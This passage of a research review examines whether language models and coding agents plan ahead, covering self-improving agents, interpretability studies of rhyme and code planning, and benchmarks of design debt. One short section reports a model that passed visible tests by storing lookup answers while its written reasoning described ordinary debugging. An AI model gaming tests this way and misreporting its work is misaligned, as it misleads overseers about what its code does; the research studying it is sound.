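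Training rewards the agent for trusting a forecast that turns out right and penalises it for trusting a wrong one. The penalty is

penalty = reward × q / (1 − q)

where q is the accuracy the designers want. If q is 75%, a wrong forecast costs three times what a right one earns. An agent that is right exactly 75% of the time breaks even, because three right forecasts pay for one wrong one. It therefore has little to gain from bluffing.

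During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. The agent solved 57.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while an otherwise similar agent trained without forecasts solved 51.0%. Part of the difference may come from the extra feedback that each forecast provided during training. Ge and colleagues also added a mode in which the agent uses its forecasts to choose actions. If it expects an action to fail or doesn't trust its forecast, it drafts alternatives and runs the one with the best forecast. In this mode, the agent's choice depends by design on a representation of the result.

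### Self-improvement without benchmark scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine use benchmark results to decide which programs to develop further. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed those results from the process. Their system, which they released in November 2026, is called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. Each generation has six steps:

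1. A language model reads the parent program's code and a summary of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements. Each one addresses a specific weakness.
2. A coding agent carries out each proposal separately, starting every time from a fresh copy of the parent. This gives seven children.
3. An ordinary script checks that each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only the files it may change. Children that fail drop out.
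4. The model reads short summaries of the remaining children, picks out the most promising few and reads their code in full. It looks for parts that work together, overlap, conflict or are incomplete.
5. The agent writes the chosen parts into another fresh copy of the parent, as one consistent design.
6. A stricter script tries out the basic operation of the new program, for instance whether every use of a tool gets a reply. If the program passes, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

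In one generation, one child program had learned to report a command's exit code, a number that shows whether the command failed. Another could read very long output without getting stuck. The researchers later tested both with a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with code 7. The first timed out, the second returned every line but not the code, and the program that combined them returned both the lines and the code.

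Sometimes the combined program also corrected a child's mistake. One child had changed the editing tool so that if it couldn't find the exact text to replace, it replaced the most similar text. If asked to change "timeout_s" in a file that contained only "timeout_ms", the tool would change the wrong setting. The combined program's tool required an exact match except for spaces at the end of a line. No benchmark task had exposed the fault, so the model may have foreseen it while reading the code. But a general preference for simple, cautious code would have led to the same edit.

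Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel Machines, running each system three times. All three systems started from the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Gödel Machines searched using feedback from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The final agents from all three systems then attempted those 60 tasks and 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during the search |
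|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 |

ELITE came within one or two tasks of the two machines on SWE-bench Pro, even though the machines had used those same tasks to guide their search. On the other two benchmarks, the machines did about as well as the first agent, while ELITE solved roughly five more tasks out of 50 than the first agent on one and three more on the other. The machines seem to have overfitted to the 60 tasks, as the simulated insects did to their three environments. With a second language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again finished behind on SWE-bench Pro and ahead on the other two, but the researchers ran each of the machines only once with that model.

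Testing is still the better way to raise the score on one particular benchmark. In another version of ELITE, the researchers ran all seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in every generation and kept the best child instead of combining them. In a single run of this version, the final agent scored 91.7% on that benchmark, but only 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot.

### How far ELITE sees

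After one run finished, Ren and colleagues tested the intermediate programs to see what the system had missed. In the first generation that produced a new parent, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh scored 3.3%, or two tasks out of 60. The same model had proposed all seven changes as improvements, so it had badly misjudged at least one.

The combined program scored 81.7%. It avoided whatever ruined the seventh child but solved one task fewer than the best child. Reading the code was enough to produce a good program, but not to find the best one available.

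The system also couldn't detect when a change made it worse. Five of the ten generations produced a new parent, and two of these scored lower than the programs they replaced. ELITE adopted them anyway because they passed the checks. The run still ended at 86.7%.

The checks were essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below where they had started, and dropped to 51.3% and 45.3% on the other two benchmarks. A model that reads code well enough to combine seven edits apparently can't be relied on to keep the program working. The checks are also small trials, since they compile the code and run parts of it. ELITE therefore tests whether a program runs before adopting it, but doesn't first measure how well it performs on real tasks.

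Unlike ANTE, ELITE doesn't record its predictions, so we can't check them individually and can only judge the programs it produces. Writing the edits out separately seems to help. When the agent implemented all seven proposals in a single program, that program scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The model may judge a change better once it can read the finished code.

### Whether the models are only remembering

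All these models were trained on an enormous number of research papers and programs, so a critic could say that they are only recalling what worked for other people and aren't looking ahead at all.

ELITE is especially open to this objection. Its first agent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, could only overwrite whole files, and it could get stuck on long output. Published coding agents have long had fixes for such problems, so a model trained on their code will have learned them. The timing of the gains fits this explanation. In the run the researchers examined, the first new parent raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added only five points. Recall explains less of the gains in another single run, in which Ren and colleagues started from an established agent, mini-swe-agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The first new version gained less than two points,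 but by the sixth the score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3%.

A model might predict an experiment's result correctly only because the result was in its training data. Wen and colleagues helped to rule this out by testing on later ideas and on unpublished ones. The main test by Mule and colleagues is less protected against this, because its ideas come from the same years as the training examples. They therefore added 705 pairs from other fields, using papers from 2024 or later.

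It is harder to rule out that a model remembers a general rule, such as which algorithms usually win competitions. Given only the task and the code, Zheng and colleagues' model was right 56.7% of the time. Adding a report on the data raised this to 61.3%, while an irrelevant report, used as a control, left it at 56.8%. The model therefore did use facts about the particular data, which account for about 4.6 points. It scored the other 6.7 points above chance without those facts, so they could come from general rules or from memories of the competitions, which are public.

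The strongest evidence against the objection is the transfer between settings in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Claude had read the same papers whether or not it received the records, so its memory of those papers can't by itself explain why the correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729 when it did. Copying from the records can't explain the rise either, because the researchers had removed all close matches. They couldn't remove close matches from Claude's original training text, though, and published knowledge probably accounts for much of the 0.628 that Claude reached without any records.

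The same goes for the Muon case. Nanochat is a public project, and Claude may have read that its Muon settings were already well chosen. But Claude is very unlikely to have read the result, which came from the researchers' own small version of Nanochat. If Claude used something it had read about Muon to work out what would happen in this version, it did what Le Verrier did with Newton's law.

A cleaner test would use changes that help in one setting and hurt in another. For example, making a program save every answer it calculates for reuse speeds it up if customers keep repeating their questions, but slows it down slightly if every question is new. A model that has only learned that saving answers helps will be right about one setting and wrong about the other, so any fixed rule like this scores exactly 50% over such pairs.

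The researchers would have to write the programs after the model's training ended, perhaps in a programming language invented for the test, and record every forecast before running anything. They could then swap the descriptions of the two settings. A model that had been right 80% of the time because it understood the settings should now be right only about 20% of the time. The test would also need more cases than the 33 unpublished pairs from 2025, because it takes about a hundred independent cases to reliably distinguish a model with a true accuracy of around 64% from random guessing.

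Even a model that passed would have shown only that it can forecast when asked. Coding agents usually write code without being asked for a forecast, so any looking ahead has to happen while they write.

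## Evidence of planning inside language models

A language model writes code one token at a time, fixing each token before it calculates the next, yet the early parts of a program have to suit the later ones. A programmer who types an opening bracket usually knows what will go inside it. The model may also have selected the contents by that point, or it may be improvising, producing a likely next token each time and fitting later code to what it has already written.

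To find out whether a language model plans ahead, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it calculates internally to produce each token. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as a word that the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain information about that word, although the model may not be using it.

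Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also to choose earlier words that prepare for it. The second condition is harder to meet. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even if it didn't know the capital. They give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on to show that a probe could predict a model's output far in advance even if the model isn't planning.

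### Chess moves and breadcrumbs

Some of the first evidence that a network uses information about future steps came from chess. The engine Leela Chess Zero contains a network that can suggest a move without playing through any variations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. They also found that altering the activations for individual squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

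Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles in which preferences the network had learned in training overrode its look-ahead when it chose a move.

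*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a language model's activations might contain information about later text. The first, which the paper calls breadcrumbs, is that information the model uses to choose the current word also helps with later words. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps with both. The second, pre-caching, is that the model computes information for a later word even though it doesn't help with the current one.

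Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with models whose training never rewarded a calculation at one token for helping with a later one. They found little sign of this pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it mattered more in larger models. A later study of Google's Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), found that pre-cached information contributed less to predicting the next few tokens than immediately useful information did. Much of what a probe can detect about later text may therefore be there by accident.

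### The rabbit experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that made sense and rhymed only when it reached the end of the line.

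A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the model's activations hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate large parts of Claude using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They then traced the second line's final word back through the features that had contributed to it. Some of these were active at the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

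When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead. In another experiment, they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

The words leading up to "habit" changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". The new line could call hunger a habit without making a comparison, so it didn't need "like". This is the preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's second condition requires.

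In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". After a first line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't lead up to it very well.

Interventions like these can show whether a feature affects the model's later output, while a probe can only show that the feature predicts it. However, a model might respond to an injected plan even if it never makes one itself. Suppression is better evidence in this respect because it removes something the model produced on its own.

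Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the others or because Claude doesn't always plan. They also chose their detailed examples from the cases where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

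### Other models, shorter plans

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open-weight models. They used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model continued the first version, they replaced its activations at one point with those from the second. If the model then rhymed with "fear", writing something like "and hoped that someone would appear", the replaced activations had controlled the rhyme.

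In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The table shows how often replacing those activations, or the ones at the last word of the first line, switched the rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

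The Qwen and Llama models had the information at the line break but didn't use it. They continued to rely on the word "fright" itself. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, as Claude had, and the next smaller Gemma model scored 0% there. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 attempts each.

A model that doesn't use the line break to plan a rhyme could still plan from the last word before it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters by pushing their activations towards a different rhyme. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When pushed towards words like "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain", so the push also changed words before the rhyme.

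The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the word it rhymed with was gone, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

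Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and could also switch the rhyme, in about 40% of cases for the larger models. But the words a model wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Usually the model began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme from earlier text only near the end.

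There is better evidence of planning over very short distances. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" rather than "a" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the model's features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing the article. Where models had wrongly chosen "a", making those features five times stronger often corrected the mistake.

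I don't think the two groups disagree as much as their conclusions suggest. In the one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the parts that carried the rhyme mostly affected words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found features for words such as "night" that became active just before the model wrote "in the night". Both results fit models that plan a phrase but rarely a whole line. In two still smaller models, Jacopin (*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, 2026) could redirect the rhyme with a change at the last token before the model answered. A correction from July 2026 adds that the same change at the line break had no effect.

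Good evidence that a model plans a whole line from the start therefore exists for only a few models, all much weaker than those that now run the leading coding agents. Planning generally increased with model size in these studies, so the leading models may well plan further ahead, but outside researchers can't examine the internals of most of them to check.

### Planning while writing code

How far ahead a model plans may also depend on what it is writing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also prepared for later ones. Models might plan further ahead in code than in verse, since an early mistake can break a whole function.

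In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, planned ahead in 60 short Python exercises it could solve. They searched for features that pointed to a token the model had not yet written. They counted this as planning only if suppressing such a feature changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the later one, and removed the later token altogether. By this test, the model planned in 13 exercises and improvised in 11. The remaining 36 fitted neither label.

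In one exercise, the model had to sort school subjects by their marks, given pairs such as English and 88. Python counts from zero, so the mark is item 1 of each pair. The program needs a comma after the list, followed by a rule that picks out item 1. A feature for "1" was active when the model was about to write the comma, eight tokens before the "1" itself. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead. The program then had no rule for sorting by mark, and it failed its tests.

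In another exercise, the task was to find the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in this formula was active before the model wrote its first bracket. Without it, the model wrote an incorrect program that added one to the answer for the previous layer.

Planning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. An earlier version of the same model, without the extra training to follow instructions, planned for the "2" but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right formula. The earlier version solved all 11 exercises in which the later version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the later version had planned.

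When Nainani and colleagues gave the later version the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of planning. The same model can therefore plan in one task and improvise in another. The functions tested were only a few lines long, though, and a feature for the digit "1" is much simpler than a design for a program.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied much longer tasks. They recorded activations from 22,714 runs in which two coding agents tried to fix real bugs, and trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

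The probes' AUC was as high as 0.83 for the program as it stood. In a further test with one of the models, their AUC for predicting how the program would do 25 steps later was about 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. A step is one round of reasoning and tool use. Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

There are simpler explanations. The agents made a median of only two edits in 52 steps, so their program must often have been unchanged 25 steps later. A probe may also pick up how hard the task is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 444 programming problems. A probe reading the model's activations before it generated any tokens predicted whether its code would pass with an AUC of 0.88, or 0.84 after controlling for problem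 length. But those activations may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a planned solution, just as a student can often tell that an exam question is too hard without having an answer in mind.

Neither study changed the activations to see whether the code would change. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only what information the activations contain, and that the agent may not use it.

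### Written plans

Coding agents can also plan in writing. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all have explicit planning modes, according to *Waypoint* (2026). The model reads the written plan as it works, so the plan can affect every later token. Researchers can easily test this by changing the plan and watching what the agent does.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plan given to a bug-fixing agent across 21,120 runs with four language models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. The other settings removed the plan, left out a step, added one, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

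The researchers scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it first reached in the right sequence. Focus falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code and fixes it at once, without writing or running tests, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus, or about 0.63 overall.

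Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and reminders helped further, but a poor plan was worse than none. Removing a step lowered performance even when the agent usually skipped that step, so a plan can affect the work without the agent following it exactly. Adding sensible steps, such as running the existing tests first, could also worsen results if those steps didn't suit how the model normally worked.

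These human-written plans describe a general procedure for fixing bugs, so they provide less evidence about what an agent gains from drafting its own design for a particular program. The closest evidence on that question concerns the reasoning that models write before their code. *RFEval* (2026) inserted altered reasoning before the answer and checked whether the answer changed to match. In code generation, the most common problem was that the code didn't follow the altered reasoning, sometimes even when the model accepted it.

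Written reasoning can also leave out what the code will do. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model trained to pass tests that it could see. If the tests for a squaring function used 3 and 4, for example, such a model might just store the answers 9 and 16. The model often used lookup tables like this, but its written reasoning described only ordinary debugging.

### Planning a line and predicting a result

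Claude's couplet has the three marks of foresight, at least where the result is the line itself. Claude represented how the line would end before beginning it, and its choice of words depended on that representation. Claude also planned suitable endings for first lines it had probably never seen, though the bot that was "helpful and green" suggests a limit to how well it can adapt.

But Claude was planning something it controls. It can make the line end in "rabbit" by writing "rabbit", whereas Le Verrier could not make Neptune appear where he had predicted. The chess network's foresight is closer to Le Verrier's, because a line of play two turns long includes the opponent's reply, which the network does not control.

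When writing a sorting program, Gemma prepared to write a "1", and the program sorted the marks correctly because of how Python treats that "1". The model may have represented the sorted list, or it may only have learned that programs like this one usually contain a "1" at that point. Similarly, a model could plan every character of a line that stores birth years as two digits without representing what subtracting them from the current year will give in 2000.

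Silva and colleagues found a signal that concerns how a program performs. To test whether the agent uses this signal, they suggest altering it and checking whether the agent's edits change. Even if the agent does use it, the signal concerns only whether the program passes its tests, and tests written in 1975 could easily have passed a program that stored years as two digits.

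## Writing code for requirements that have not been stated

A program that stores years as two digits can pass every test in 1975, so a better test of its author's foresight is to add a requirement later and see how much of the program has to change. Programmers call code extensible if they can add to it without rewriting much of it.

A program's structure gets harder to change as more work comes to depend on it. Choosing between two and four digits for the year takes a moment when the program is a single file. Twenty-five years later, someone has to find and change every file, form and report that contains a date. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared this to borrowing money, and programmers now use "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick solution creates later.

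### A search tool that starts with Python

Most coding benchmarks can't detect this kind of debt, because the agent never has to build on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems that do require this. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own code, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

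In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It finds patterns in the structure of the code, such as every call to a certain function, whatever is inside the brackets.
4. It selects particular kinds of code element and can fix what it finds automatically.
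5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

The quickest way through the first checkpoint is to write "python" and ".py" wherever the program needs them. At the second, the agent has to find all those places. If it had kept a table of languages and file extensions, it could mostly add rows. The third checkpoint is harder because the tool must now handle each language's grammar. If the agent writes structural search, selection and automatic fixing separately for each language, the three new languages at the end need nine new pieces of code, but they need only three if it has put the differences between languages behind a common interface.

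A careful designer could have anticipated some of the later requirements. The first specification allows only Python, yet it lets each search rule list the languages it applies to and requires every result to name its language. Both details would be odd if the tool were only ever going to search Python. Nothing in the specification suggests structural search, though.

### Structural erosion

One agent's search tool ended up with a 117-line function with branches for every kind of rule. In another problem, Claude Opus 4.7 first used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, and the function had grown from 38 lines to 240.

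Orlanski and colleagues call this pattern structural erosion, and measure it by how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. A function with no decisions has one path, and each simple either-or decision adds another. Erosion is then

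erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, and two functions with 25 lines and a CC of 4 each. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. If someone splits the large function into four with a CC of about 6 each, erosion drops to zero, even though the program still has the same decision points.

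Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. None of the 15 models finished any problem, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. That score partly measures reliability, because a checkpoint counts only if all earlier tests still pass. An agent that makes one mistake at the second of eight checkpoints and never repairs it can score at most one out of eight, however extensible its code is. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints when only the tests for the new requirement are counted.

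The researchers also measured 473 Python projects that people maintain. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, and it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The speeds are hard to compare because each agent step adds a whole new feature, while each human step is the gap between two versions sampled from a project's history, which may be days or years apart. Up to 30 versions were sampled per project. The human sample also leaves out projects that people no longer maintain.

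Better instructions improved the code at the start. One prompt warned against overgrown functions and needless code, and another asked for a plan before any coding. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with the first prompt and to 0.29 with the second. But across models, quality still declined by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, as it had without the prompts. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2% with the first prompt and 8.2% with the second.

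Models released since then have barely improved on the strictest score, according to Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. The table shows one run for each model.

| Model | New and all earlier tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
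| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or illustrates. The newer models do better on these tests, but GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196 on the strictest score.

### The same task from two starting points

A later checkpoint may be harder because of the agent's earlier code, or because it requires more work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent does each task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Five coding systems, each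 with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Both runs start from identical code on the first change. The runs labelled as the agent's own did 1.8 points better there, so chance differences between runs don't explain the loss.

The next table splits the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed some earlier test when the new task began. The percentages show how often the agent solved the new task with all earlier tests passing.

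| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | From developers' code | From the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The harm therefore comes almost entirely from earlier mistakes. In one case, an agent had to change a program so that it could read text directly instead of from a file. The agent's code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and it failed the tests. On the next task, the agent found this faulty method in the code and used it again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

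Some of the 14-point gap comes from the scoring, since an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it, and the agent can't see the tests. But agents with inherited failures also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone. Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage when the inherited code passed every test. The 2.3-point difference in favour of the agents' own code could be chance.

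### Whether eroded code holds agents back

SlopCodeBench seems to show agents piling up technical debt, while SWE-Maintain finds that code that passes its tests carries hardly any. One reason for the difference is that SlopCodeBench's erosion measure describes how the code is structured, while SWE-Maintain measures whether the next task succeeds. In SlopCodeBench's own data, erosion has almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Higher erosion does go with a slightly higher cost for the next checkpoint (0.17), but program length predicts that cost much better (0.50).

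Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment, *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. They gave four models a report after every round of edits, listing functions with a CC above 6 and changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't reach. A control group got reminders without any measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the control group's final erosion was between 0.43 and 0.70 for three of the models and only 0.05 for the fourth. With the reports, erosion never rose above 0.022 at any checkpoint, but correctness on the hidden tests did not clearly change, and one analysis suggested a small loss.

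The agents seem to have done much of this by splitting functions into smaller ones, as in the example with four pieces. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, just 8–18% of the improvement remained for those three models. The agents can clearly limit erosion when something alerts them to it, but short functions don't help much with supporting Go and Rust if each one still assumes the file is in Python.

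The tasks also differ in size. The typical change in SWE-Maintain is 17 lines in a project that people designed, so the agent inherits most of its structure from them and has few chances to make bad choices. In SlopCodeBench the agent chooses all of the structure itself, and may have to work with its choices for seven more checkpoints. Even those programs are small. Chapados and colleagues expect simple structure to help in much larger ones, but nobody has yet shown this. It would matter for systems such as ELITE that keep rebuilding their own code.

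SWE-Maintain's most reassuring result also depends on which cases it includes. Only a third of the pairs qualify, and their tasks are easier. Agents starting from the developers' code solve 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the rest. More importantly, a bad design can cause a test failure. An agent that built its search tool around regular expressions might fail the third checkpoint for that reason. Its code would then count as having an inherited failure and be excluded from the comparison meant to detect design debt.

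Some code that passed at first failed later. One agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python, in which some old names no longer exist. The developer had defined the names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed that task and the next. By the third task, the project had new code that relied on the old names, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. This resembles a small year-2000 problem. However, comparing the agent's version with the developer's is a little unfair to the agent, because people wrote the new code for a file in which the names were defined, and might have written it differently for the agent's version.

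### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, often reject code that works. They may expect it to cause trouble later, or it may not fit the project's style.

Senior SWE-Bench gives one score for working code and a stricter "tasteful" score that also covers design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score of four leading models, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful score, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%, respectively. These results suggest that writing code that suits a project takes somewhat different skills from writing code that works.

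FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. It makes 81% fewer wrong judgements than other leading benchmarks, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark's second version in November 2026, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model.

In working projects, the damage may be smaller than these scores suggest. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural smells (signs of poor overall structure) after Java projects adopted coding agents. This may be due as much to the people who review the code as to the agents that write it.

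### Whether agents should guess

The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench instructs the agent to write a program that fully solves the specification, and adds, "That is all you need to do." Even the prompts about quality don't mention later requirements. An agent that hard-codes Python has followed its instructions, so the result is weak evidence that it couldn't have looked ahead.

Many engineers would say it was right not to write code for unstated requirements. Extreme programming, a method from the 1990s, has the slogan "You aren't gonna need it". Guesses about future needs are often wrong, and code written for them still has to be tested, read and maintained. Edward Lee's observation that most large software grew through repeated revision also supports this view.

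A little arithmetic shows when the slogan holds. If preparing for a requirement costs c now and saves R later, and the requirement arrives with probability p, preparing is worthwhile when

p × R > c

Suppose a table of languages takes five minutes to write and would save an hour if a second language were needed later. It is worth writing if the chance of a second language is above one in twelve. A general system for structural search might take two days to build and save three, so it is worth building only if the chance of needing it is above two in three. A designer with foresight would write the table and leave the system for later.

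How often later requirements can be foreseen is partly a factual question. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 requirements that came up in the later stages of 61 programming tasks. AI agents rated each requirement using only what was known before it came up, and one of the researchers reviewed the ratings. The general direction was foreseeable for 42 requirements. Only 16 had enough information available to build the feature early without much risk. Another 85 depended on new information or took a new direction. In one task, for instance, a request to check web server modules came with a request to format lengths of time.

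These figures support the slogan as a rule against building features early. They are weaker evidence against making a feature easy to add later, since a table of languages is useful whichever language is added next.

Agents often fail even when they know all the requirements in advance, so a lack of information about the future can't be the only thing holding them back. In Feng and colleagues' tests, agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got the full list at the outset and had to build everything in one session, and 51.6% when the requirements came one stage at a time. Agents also had more sessions to work in when the requirements came in stages, so the difference doesn't show that advance knowledge does harm.

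Agents do better when asked to design for later users. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a library, a collection of code for other programs to use, and three other agents then wrote programs with it. The designer knew which features the library needed but saw only two or three of the programs. The score combined how correct and how simple the resulting programs were. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 48.9, slightly above the 46.6 for established libraries written by people. Programs written without a library scored 34.3.

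Some of this success probably comes from memory, since the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established human library in 11 of the 15 tasks. They were weaker at anticipating how people would want to use what they built. In a sample of programs that were longer than necessary, the researchers traced 64% of cases to libraries that were rigid or awkward to use and only 14% to missing features.

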